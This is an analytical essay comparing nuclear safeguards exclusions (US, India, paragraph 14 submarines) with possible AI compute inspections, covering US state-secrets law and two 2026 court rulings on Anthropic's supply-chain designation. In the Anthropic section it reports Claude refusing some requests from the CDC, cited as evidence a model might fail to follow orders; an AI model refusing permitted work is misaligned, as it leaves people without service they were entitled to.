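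The US safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in December 1980. Article 1 permits safeguards on nuclear material in all American facilities, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance". The agreement does not define that phrase, and the United States alone decides which facilities it covers. The United States must give the IAEA a list of the facilities that are not excluded, and can add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". The IAEA alone then chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect.

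The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear facilities. The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* explains that when a company applies to build a commercial plant, the commission nominates it for the list of facilities eligible for IAEA inspection. Federal agencies then assess whether the plant has direct national security significance, Congress reviews the updated list, and the State Department sends it to the IAEA. The government has therefore normally decided a plant's status before the plant opens and before anyone asks to inspect it.

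The United States can remove a facility from the list at any time. It must normally notify the IAEA in advance and state how much nuclear material the facility holds, but "in exceptional circumstances" it may skip the advance notice. It can also leave the facility on the list and move the material to an unlisted one, provided it tells the IAEA first. It does not have to give a reason in either case.

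The government has nevertheless listed most of the civilian industry. The list had more than 200 facilities in 1980 and about 300 in 2017, according to White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. Of those 300, about 250 were under the NRC and 29 belonged to the Department of Energy.

| Period | IAEA inspections in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1981 to 1990 | 209, at 14 facilities, including six power stations and six fuel plants |
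| 1994 to 2017 | More than 600, at five Energy Department facilities |
| 2014 and 2015 | One each year at a commercial enrichment plant in New Mexico |
| December 2020 | One facility under regular inspection, a plutonium store at Savannah River |

The IAEA has inspected only about 20 American facilities, mainly because it had little reason to spend money on more. In the early 1970s, governments calculated that fully inspecting every eligible American and British facility would double the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed concentrating inspections on plants that had advanced designs or competed internationally, and the IAEA adopted the idea. The last entry in the table comes from the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, which also lists four commercial plants that only send the IAEA their nuclear material accounts.

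In 1993, President Clinton offered to place surplus weapons material under safeguards. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) records that the United States had requested every inspection since that year.

Those visits are still useful evidence about mixed facilities. Inspectors entered storage vaults at Y-12 in Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons, and at a Virginia company that makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors. At each site the government opened the part that held surplus material and kept the rest closed. The same could be done at a data centre with a classified enclave. But the government chose these vaults itself, so the visits are not evidence of how it would respond if inspectors asked to enter a room it wanted to keep closed.

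The long list of eligible plants is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because neither companies nor the government had much to gain from a strategic designation. A listed plant had roughly a one in fifteen chance of ever being inspected, and the agreement did not limit what the United States could do with its nuclear material. An agreement that capped training runs would give AI developers and the government more reason to seek such a designation.

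### The exclusion in the Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden parts of a weapons programme close to sites they were already visiting. The IAEA responded with a model Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear work and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. The United States signed its version in 1998, and it took effect in January 2009.

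The American version of the protocol adds two provisions to the model. Article 1.b excludes any case where applying the protocol would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to locations or information associated with them. Article 1.c allows managed access to protect the same activities, locations and information, using nearly the same measures as the Chemical Weapons Convention permits.

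The 1980 agreement excludes whole facilities, while the protocol excludes "instances", so the government can refuse access to one room or refuse one kind of measurement and allow the rest of the visit. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) says that managed access may suit installations where civilian and national security work take place side by side. However, the protocol's exclusion is broader in one respect, because it also protects "information", which could be anywhere, including in the office of a company with no military equipment.

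The U.S. State Department claims "sole discretion" over when to use the exclusion, and leaves each decision to the department or agency whose secrets are involved, subject to the President's authority. The Pentagon would therefore decide about its own secrets. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) points out that the Pentagon does not have to justify its decision to the IAEA or to other governments. The exclusion covers everything under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to the same paper, and this can include facilities owned and run by contractors if the work is critical to US military superiority.

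A clause like section 307 in an AI agreement could cover a commercial data centre with no classified chips, if the Pentagon called its work critical. The US government told the IAEA in advance that it would make "full and repeated use" of its exclusion and managed access rights, so frequent refusals would not have been a surprise.

The exclusion also limits what inspectors know about. The government declares only unclassified activities where it expects to be able to give the IAEA enough access to check the declaration. The IAEA can ask to take environmental samples at an undeclared location, but the government can refuse, and it has already ruled out such sampling at current and former nuclear weapons production sites. An inspecting body would know if it was refused entry to a site, but it might never learn how many places a government had left out of its declaration.

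For most other places, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already visiting the site. The NRC's *Additional Protocol* explains that private companies must report relevant work, such as making parts for enrichment equipment, and admit inspectors to check it. Under the U.S. Code, government staff must accompany the inspectors at all times.

Russia and China accepted much less than the United States did. Uribe and colleagues found that both countries had removed all the articles on short-notice visits from their protocols. Russia also excluded anything that would endanger its security or "national interest", a phrase that could cover commercial advantage.

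The IAEA could accept such a broad American exclusion because its inspections were meant to reassure other countries about fairness and to give the agency practice, not to check whether the United States had nuclear weapons, which everyone already knew. *22 USC 8101* calls American participation "completely voluntary". Inspections under an AI agreement that limited the United States itself would have to check whether it was keeping to the limit, and inspectors could not tell China whether it was if Washington could exclude any data centre at its sole discretion.

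### Paragraph 14 and nuclear submarines

Countries without nuclear weapons have a much narrower exclusion. The treaty forbids them to make nuclear explosives, but not to use nuclear material for other military purposes. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for their safeguards agreements, covers those other military uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) says the drafters included it specifically for submarines. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, describes naval propulsion as one use mentioned during the negotiations. The final wording does not limit the paragraph to ships.

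Philippe (2014) quotes its opening words, under which a state may "exercise its discretion" to use safeguarded material in an activity that does not require safeguards. The state must then meet several conditions:

- **Notice.** It tells the IAEA about the activity.
- **A stated purpose.** It makes clear that the use does not break any earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will use the material for nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards.
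- **A limited period.** It agrees an arrangement with the IAEA that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
- **Continued accounting.** It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
- **Return.** Safeguards apply again as soon as the material goes back into a peaceful activity.

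The paragraph also protects the state's secrets. The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The IAEA therefore knows how much uranium has left safeguards and roughly when it should return, but not how the submarine works.

This design is better than the American exclusion because the state cannot act alone, the amount of excluded material is known, and the exclusion is supposed to end. A similar rule for AI would require a government to report how many chips it was removing from inspection and the date they would return.

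Safeguards are weakest while the nuclear material is exempt from them, because a submarine's reactor can run for decades without refuelling and the IAEA relies largely on the state's word during that time. *Run Silent, Run Deep, Sink IAEA Safeguards*, an InDepthNews commentary by a specialist who has followed the subject since 1987, calls the paragraph that allows this exemption a "loophole" or "grey area". In 2014, Philippe traced the concern to Brazil's submarine programme and Iran's declared interest in naval reactors. A state that wanted a bomb could say that it was enriching uranium for a submarine, and would then have a lawful reason to keep the product away from inspectors.

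### Australia and Brazil in 2026

No state had completed an arrangement under paragraph 14 before Brazil and Australia began negotiating theirs. Brazil opened talks in 2022 under a similar article in a safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina. The talks cover a submarine that Brazil is building itself and that will run on low-enriched uranium. Australia opened talks in 2023, after agreeing to obtain nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its defence partnership with the United States and Britain. As of November 2026, neither negotiation appears to have produced a finished, public arrangement.

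The Australian case is more controversial because its submarines will use weapons-grade uranium. China has led the opposition, and the IAEA has circulated several critical papers, which do not necessarily give the agency's own view. According to one from 2023, the project would need about two tonnes or more of highly enriched uranium, and there was no experience of suspending safeguards in this way. Another, circulated in 2024, put the amount at four tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear explosives. That is 25 kilograms each, the IAEA's threshold for one device, so two tonnes would still be enough for 80.

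A third paper, circulated by the IAEA in 2025, objected that Australia's case differed from ordinary safeguards as much as "a tiger and a cat", because nuclear-weapon states would be giving the material to a country without such weapons. Australia replies that it will receive the fuel in sealed reactor units that it doesn't need to open, and that it will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel. Removing the uranium would also disable the submarine and require equipment that Australia says it will not build. These are good reasons to think Australia will comply, but they depend on the particular reactor, and another country could cite the precedent without offering the same protection.

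The parties also disagree about who may approve an arrangement. Paragraph 14 requires the agreement of "the Agency", which could mean the IAEA's staff or its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has said he will take any arrangement to the Board. China wants all member states to take part in the discussion. The drafters left this question open in the early 1970s, and governments are now settling it during a dispute about one military alliance.

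### India's separation plan

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998, and for decades most countries would not sell it reactors or uranium. In 2005 the United States offered to help lift those restrictions if India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. India published its separation plan in 2006.

India's separation plan listed 22 power reactors, in operation or under construction, and classified 14 of them as civilian. This would raise the share of India's nuclear generating capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65% by 2014. Four of the 14 were already under safeguards, and two more, which Russia was supplying, would have been even without the plan. The plan therefore opened only eight reactors that India could have kept closed to inspectors, and another eight stayed closed. India also left its fast breeder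 reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, off the civilian list.

India applied its own test of what was civilian, based mainly on whether safeguards on a facility would harm national security. The plan also excluded any facility in "a larger hub of strategic significance", even if the facility did no strategic work itself. A government could use the same rule to exclude an entirely commercial data centre because it stood next to a military one. But India did not always exclude whole sites. At Tarapur, it put only two of the four power reactors under safeguards.

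India promised to accept safeguards on all future civilian reactors, but kept "the sole right to determine such reactors as civilian". The promise therefore did not commit India to open any particular new reactor to inspectors, although a foreign supplier would normally insist on safeguards for anything it sold.

The physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana argued in 2006 that the plan would help India make more weapons, because India was short of uranium and importing fuel for its civilian reactors would let it use more of its own for bombs. Other critics complained that India was getting the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it, and that a state that drew up its own list of facilities for inspection could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

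Ashley Tellis, who had advised the US government on the deal, argued that India already had enough uranium for any arsenal it was likely to want. Supporters added that without the deal, only the six reactors already under safeguards would be inspected. Both arguments have some force, but Tellis's is about India's intentions, and imported fuel still made a larger arsenal possible. The supporters' argument is stronger because nobody had a realistic way to make India open all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

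India's arrangement is also harder to undo than the American one. Under its 2008 safeguards agreement, a listed facility stays under safeguards until India and the IAEA jointly decide that it can no longer be used for relevant nuclear work. India had great freedom in choosing which facilities to list, but it cannot move a listed reactor back to the military side on its own. Critics noticed a possible loophole in the preamble, which mentions unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. India has not used that wording to withdraw a reactor, and by the end of 2014 it had placed all 14 under safeguards.

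### Uranium can be weighed, but computation cannot

These arrangements depend on the physical properties of uranium and plutonium. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that both are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Obtaining them is also the hardest step in making a bomb, so tracking them addresses most of the danger.

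Inspectors use a kind of bookkeeping to check that nuclear material in civilian facilities has not been diverted to military use. Suppose a plant starts the month with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 1,050 left. If the inspectors measure 1,048, two kilograms are unaccounted for. They compare that figure with their instruments' margin of error and with the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. If they doubt the result, they can measure the plutonium again.

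Counting AI chips does not reveal diversion in this way. If the operator of the 20,000-chip hall described earlier switches every chip to undeclared military work for six hours a night, inspectors will still find 20,000 chips after 30 days. By then the operator will have diverted 3.6 million chip-hours, as many as if it had used a quarter of the chips for military work full-time. Inspectors cannot measure past computation directly and can only examine records made at the time, which are weak evidence if the operator could have altered them.

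Short diversions can add up to a large training run, because developers can save a model's state and resume from it. On the campus of 100,000 chips described earlier, the 97,000 commercial chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 30 days of continuous work, or about 119 nights at six hours a night.

The condition that material must return to safeguards is also weaker for chips. Used reactor fuel has a different composition from fresh fuel, so inspectors can check whether returned fuel fits the declared use, if the navy lets them examine it. A chip returns from military work unchanged, so inspectors cannot make the same check. The model it helped to train may never return to safeguards, or the company may copy the weights into its commercial business without the inspectors noticing.

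Some nuclear plants, like data centres, can switch between civilian and military use. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb-grade uranium, and a power reactor's operator can produce better weapons plutonium by removing the fuel early. But these changes leave physical evidence of a kind that deleted computing jobs do not. Inspectors can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and find particles of highly enriched uranium long after the operator has gone back to making reactor fuel.

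Legal approvals also slow the switch to classified work. A technician can move unclassified military jobs onto commercial chips in minutes, but classified work cannot lawfully begin until the government approves the room, the network and the staff. That delay would make a sudden claim that a whole commercial hall had become secret less believable, though it would not stop a government that was willing to ignore its own rules.

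Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends the nuclear comparison on other grounds, namely the size of the sites and the concentration of the chip supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His argument supports using the nuclear model to find and list data centres, but it gives much less support to the idea that chips a state has assigned to civilian or military use will stay in that use.

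Baker is more hopeful that verification features built into the chips could fill this gap, if researchers can make them secure and protect users' privacy. He also points out that governments have accepted comparable risks to their secrets before. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A government that refused to list its large AI data centres would be asking for more secrecy for them than Washington or Moscow had for its nuclear weapon bases.

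## State secrets privilege and contractor immunity in US courts

If the US government turned inspectors away from a data centre by claiming it was secret, someone might ask a US court to decide whether the claim was true. Two sets of rules would then favour the government and its contractors. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit, and the contractor defences protect companies from paying damages for work the government told them to do. These rules only limit lawsuits and damages, and do not give the government or a company any right to refuse an inspector whom a treaty entitles to enter.

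### How the government claims the privilege

The oldest of the leading cases is *Totten v. United States* (1876), a claim for a spy's unpaid wages. President Lincoln hired William Lloyd in 1861 to report on Confederate troops and forts for $200 a month, but the government paid only his expenses. After the war, his estate sued for the rest. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim without deciding whether Lloyd had earned the money, because a trial would have exposed an arrangement that both sides had agreed to keep secret. Courts must dismiss a case at the outset where this rule applies, but it covers little beyond secret agreements of this kind.

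Most claims of secrecy follow *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) instead. An Air Force B-29 had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. Courts have since developed the ruling into a procedure with four steps:

1. **The claim.** Only the government can claim the privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must do so formally, after considering the matter personally.
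2. **The test.** The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military or similar secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look. The judge may read a secret explanation in private, and sometimes the evidence itself.
3. **The evidence.** If the claim succeeds, the evidence leaves the case, however badly the other side needs it.
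4. **The case.** The lawsuit continues if it can. It ends if the plaintiff cannot prove her case without the evidence, if the defendant loses a valid defence, or if any trial would risk exposing the secret.

Suppose an engineer says that an AI developer fired her for reporting that it had moved a forbidden training run into a classified enclave. To prove that her report was true, she asks for the enclave's register of computing jobs. The developer cannot claim the state secrets privilege, but the Secretary of War can join the case and claim it. If the judge agrees, the engineer must rely on unclassified emails and on what she saw in the commercial halls, and she might lose even if her report was true.

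The government has stepped into private lawsuits in this way before. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men accused a Boeing subsidiary of arranging the CIA flights that took them to be tortured. The government intervened before the company had answered the complaint, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five.

*Reynolds* shows the risk of judges ruling on a secrecy claim without reading the documents. The Supreme Court never read the accident report, which the Air Force later declassified. In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found a copy. It described poor maintenance, including the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires, and contained little about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case for fraud, but an appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that details of the aircraft and its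 mission might have been worth protecting at the time. That may be so, but the report would also have helped the widows prove negligence.

*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) arose after the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft because its builders were badly behind schedule. The builders blamed the government for withholding what it knew about stealth technology, but they could not prove this without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the dispute, so the government could not recover about $1.35 billion it had paid, and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they claimed. An AI developer in a dispute with the Pentagon over a secret contract might likewise find that no court would settle it.

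In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed the government to block evidence about a CIA prison in Poland, even though the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to give the evidence for a Polish criminal investigation. The Supreme Court reasoned that confirmation from the CIA's own contractors would amount to confirmation from the CIA. The same reasoning could stop a developer's staff from confirming in court that a data centre did intelligence work, even after newspapers had reported it.

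Polish prosecutors had earlier asked the United States for help under a legal assistance treaty, and it had refused. The executive branch made that decision as part of its dealings with another state, and the privilege became relevant only when Zubaydah's lawyers went to an American court. A refusal to admit inspectors would be the same kind of decision, and the inspection treaty would determine whether it was a breach.

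In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men from California accused the FBI of spying on them because of their religion. They relied on a 1978 surveillance law that lets judges review some secret material in private. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this procedure did not replace the state secrets privilege, which the law never mentions. If Congress wanted judges to review AI security designations in private, it would have to say clearly that the government could not use the privilege to end the review.

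### What protects contractors

A contractor cannot claim the government's privilege, but it may have defences of its own. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because Congress had validly authorised the work and the company had done only what the government told it to.

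*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) extended similar protection to the design of military equipment. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

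- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not

A developer that sells the Pentagon its ordinary commercial model would struggle to meet *Boyle*'s requirement for government-approved specifications, since the government did not specify how to build it. But if the Pentagon approved a precise limit on how often a custom model could refuse orders, and the developer kept to that limit and disclosed the risks it knew about, *Boyle* might protect the developer when the model obeyed an order it should have refused.

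The Supreme Court ruled against contractors twice in 2026. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, immigration detainees in Colorado had sued the company that ran their detention centre for forcing them to clean it and paying them a dollar a day for other work. GEO replied that it was carrying out its government contract, and tried to appeal as soon as a judge rejected that argument. The Court held that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence against liability but not a right to avoid a trial. A contractor that loses the argument must therefore normally wait until the case ends to appeal.

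*Hencely v. Fluor* arose from a suicide bombing at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan. A wounded soldier sued Fluor, a contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, who worked on the base. The Court allowed his claims to proceed even though the attack happened in a war zone, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he sued over. A contractor therefore cannot avoid a lawsuit over its own mistakes just because it was working for the military.

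None of these companies was trying to keep an inspector out. If Congress required developers to admit AI inspectors, and officials arrived with a warrant, a developer could not cite *Yearsley* or *Boyle* to refuse them entry. The defences might help it later, for example if the government ordered it to open a data hall and a customer then sued over lost computing time.

### The hazardous waste at Area 51

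One American lawsuit did concern the inspection of a secret site. In 1994, former workers at an Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, known as Area 51, sued over its waste disposal. They said that hazardous materials had burned in open pits for years and that the smoke had made them ill. They wanted to know what they had breathed, partly so that their doctors could treat them. Several used false names because they feared punishment for talking about the base. One of the workers, Walter Kasza, died during the case, and his widow Stella continued it.

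Their lawyer, Jonathan Turley, brought two lawsuits under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. One accused the Air Force of breaking the Act. The other accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then headed by Carol Browner, of failing to inspect the base and inventory its waste, as the Act requires for federal sites.

The privilege defeated the lawsuit against the Air Force. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall formally claimed it, giving the judges a public explanation and a secret one to read in private. Her claim covered environmental data, which could reveal much about a secret programme because chemical residues can show what materials a base works with. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the subject of the lawsuit was itself a state secret. The court accepted that the government may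 withhold even harmless-looking facts if an adversary could piece them together. The same argument could apply to the number of chips in an enclave or its monthly electricity use.

The lawsuit against the EPA ended differently. While it was pending, EPA officials inspected the base and made the inventory, so the trial judge, Philip Pro, had no reason to order an inspection. But the Act also gives the public a right to see the results, and Pro held that the EPA had to release them unless the President granted an exemption.

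On 29 September 1995, President Clinton exempted the base from any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information to an unauthorised person, finding that the exemption was in the "paramount interest" of the United States. His order left every other legal requirement in force. The Air Force still had to handle its waste lawfully, and the EPA could still check that it did, but neither had to publish what the inspectors found.

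Under the Act, such an exemption lasts for at most a year, and the President must report each one to Congress. Clinton and his successors renewed it year after year, so the time limit has done little to end the secrecy. The renewals do provide a regular public record that the exemption exists and who signed it. Section 307, which lets the President refuse chemical weapons inspections, does not require such a record.

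The case undermines any claim that inspectors cannot enter a site because its work is secret. At Groom Lake, the government let inspectors in but kept their findings from the public. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors see an enclave's records but report only whether the operator had kept to the limit.

The EPA's inspectors, however, were American officials, so the government could give them security clearances and punish them if they talked. The workers could not see the results and had to trust that the EPA had inspected the site properly. A foreign government would be in a similar position if American officials inspected a data centre on its behalf, and would have less reason to trust them. It would probably insist on inspectors it had helped to choose, and the Groom Lake inspection is no evidence that the US government would let them in.

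### Two rulings on Anthropic

The Area 51 workers lost access to their evidence, but Anthropic had much more evidence available when it challenged its designation as a supply chain risk, because the government filed its whole administrative record on the California court's public docket. Two courts considered the same events under different laws and reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
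|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Procedural errors | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Reason for the designation | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the government deserves deference on national security. But she found that even "maximum deference" could not justify the designation, because the Pentagon had no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage. The law covers covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied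 it a chance to respond before the ban.

Lin did not need to make a military judgment of her own to reach these conclusions. She compared the Pentagon's conduct with the law's requirements and with its own earlier statements:

- The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none contained that explanation.
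- Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.
- Michael prepared the assessment one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.
- On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later his next declaration discussed only the risk from updates.

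A judge could ask the same kinds of questions about a data centre's designation without learning what was inside it. For instance, the date on the assessment might show whether officials decided the site was secret before or after inspectors asked to see it.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more willing to accept the Pentagon's judgment. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

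In September the court said that decisions involving assessments of national security call for "more deference", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this meant the Secretary's decision only had to be reasonable and the court would read ambiguous law in the government's favour.

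Much depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the supply chain Act, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the word must imply bad intent, like the words around it. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao thought the law concerned "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". They took "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something, which a developer does whenever it trains a model.

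The two courts also weighed the same evidence differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin gave the refusals little weight because the agency was using the commercial model and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. The appeals court counted them as evidence that Claude might fail in combat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern.

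Mondaq reports that the appeals court held the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic advance notice to be harmless. The court also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that this conflicts with the California findings. The courts' differing treatment of hostile intent is not a direct conflict, because the appeals court accepted that the other law might require such intent.

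Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the Act against "intentionally subversive acts" carried out by deception, and warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a security threat. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the case, agrees with the majority. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm. The point about risk is fair, but it would apply to almost any software supplier, so it gives officials very wide discretion over which to exclude.

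The outcome of both disputes could still change. Anthropic's October petition asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's argument that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. According to Foretek, the government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by late November. Morse predicts that the court will agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in the executive's favour.

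Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal in the California case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published after the September ruling, reported a permanent injunction and no further action in the California case.

### How far a court would question a designation

A judge could question a strategic designation only if someone sued, and that might never happen. The foreign inspectors would have little chance of suing. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation is not automatically enforceable in American courts, so Congress would probably have to give them a right to sue. Anthropic sued because its designation threatened to cost it billions of dollars, but a developer that wanted to keep inspectors out would welcome a security designation and have no reason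 to challenge it. The more likely plaintiffs are a dismissed employee or a developer that wanted to prove its compliance and could not, and either would have to show a concrete injury.

The chances of a successful challenge would then depend on who made the decision. Judges can review most decisions by a cabinet secretary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Lin used to strike down Hegseth's designation as arbitrary. The Supreme Court has held that this Act does not cover the President. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it added that courts may not review how the President uses discretion given to him by law. Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers was the main one it lost in California. A clause like section 307 would therefore be very hard to challenge unless the President had violated a constitutional right such as free speech.

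Courts are also reluctant to second-guess decisions about who may see secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board could not review the reasons for denying a worker a security clearance, because Congress had not authorised it to. A judge would probably treat the Pentagon's approval of a classified room similarly, but might still ask whether officials had approved the room and whether the approval covered more than that room.

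When a court reviews a cabinet secretary's designation, the wording of the law could matter more than the judge's general attitude to security. If the law let officials exclude any site where access "may" cause harm, a court that followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would ask whether harm was possible, and the officials' motive might hardly matter. If the law required written findings, a defined area and an explanation of why managed access would not work, a judge could check each of these, as Lin did. The judge could then find a designation unlawful because the explanation was missing, even without being able to tell whether the secrets were real.

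The state secrets privilege could stop even that review, since the government might refuse to disclose the findings. The privilege would probably be less useful for withholding dates, signatures and the outline of the designated area, though those might be secret too if the government had never acknowledged the enclave's existence.

Under current law, an American court would probably examine a secretary's legal authority, the procedure and any obvious contradictions in the record. It would rarely overrule the Pentagon's judgment that a site is secret. Even a successful challenge might not gain inspectors entry, because officials could correct the paperwork and reissue the designation.

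It would also take too long to help them. Anthropic filed its case on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit granted its request for an expedited hearing, but the ruling still came 200 days after the filing. In that time, the commercial halls on the campus of 100,000 chips described earlier could have completed six forbidden training runs.

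## Why a state or company might label commercial training as military

Since an American court would probably act too late to help inspectors, much depends on whether a government would want to make a false security claim. Only the government can make a designation, but the company runs the data centre, bids for defence contracts and decides where most of the work happens. The government and the company share only some of their reasons for keeping inspectors out.

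### What each would gain

A government might refuse inspection to keep a lead over a rival. Baker and colleagues point out that a state limiting its AI development while others carry on could end up at a strategic disadvantage. A government that distrusted its rival might therefore want one large site where training could continue unobserved, even if it had not decided to break the agreement. A government that had already exceeded the limit would have a more urgent reason to refuse, because inspectors might find the evidence. Neither of these governments would be protecting a military secret, unlike one that had kept to every limit but refused because inspectors would pass a room where analysts were using a model on intelligence files.

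The company's interests are mostly commercial, and the main one is protecting trade secrets. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI developers would have similar fears. The register of chip use that Scher and Thiergart describe would include saved versions of the model, its training data, its settings and everything else needed to repeat the training run. They consider it so private that inspectors should probably use it only in encrypted form or inside a data centre that both sides trust.

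Delay would also cost money. Suppose an inspection lasted 84 hours, the normal maximum for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and stopped all 97,000 commercial chips on the campus described earlier. The company would lose about 8.1 million chip-hours, worth about $16 million at an assumed $2 each. Inspectors would not normally need to stop the chips, so the real cost should be much lower, but the company could not be sure of that in advance.

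A company might gain most from escaping the limit itself. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that technology lobbyists turned Congress away from strict safety rules by arguing that the rules would give China the advantage. A company with a defence contract could make the same argument against inspecting a particular building.

| Situation | What the government wants | What the company wants |
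|---|---|---|
| A planned training run would exceed the limit, and the armed forces want the model | Refusal | Refusal |
| Inspectors might learn trade secrets but no military ones | Inspection, so that it can demand the same access abroad | Refusal |
| Foreign customers doubt that the company keeps to the limit, and the site has a classified enclave | Refusal | Inspection |
| The company suspects a domestic competitor of exceeding the limit | Depends on how much it values the competitor's work | Inspection of the competitor |

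A government and a company are most likely to label commercial training as military to avoid inspection when both want a model that the rules forbid, because neither has a reason to expose the other. Otherwise, one of them has a reason to object. For example, if the US government wanted to inspect Chinese data centres, it might well put that access ahead of protecting an American company's trade secrets.

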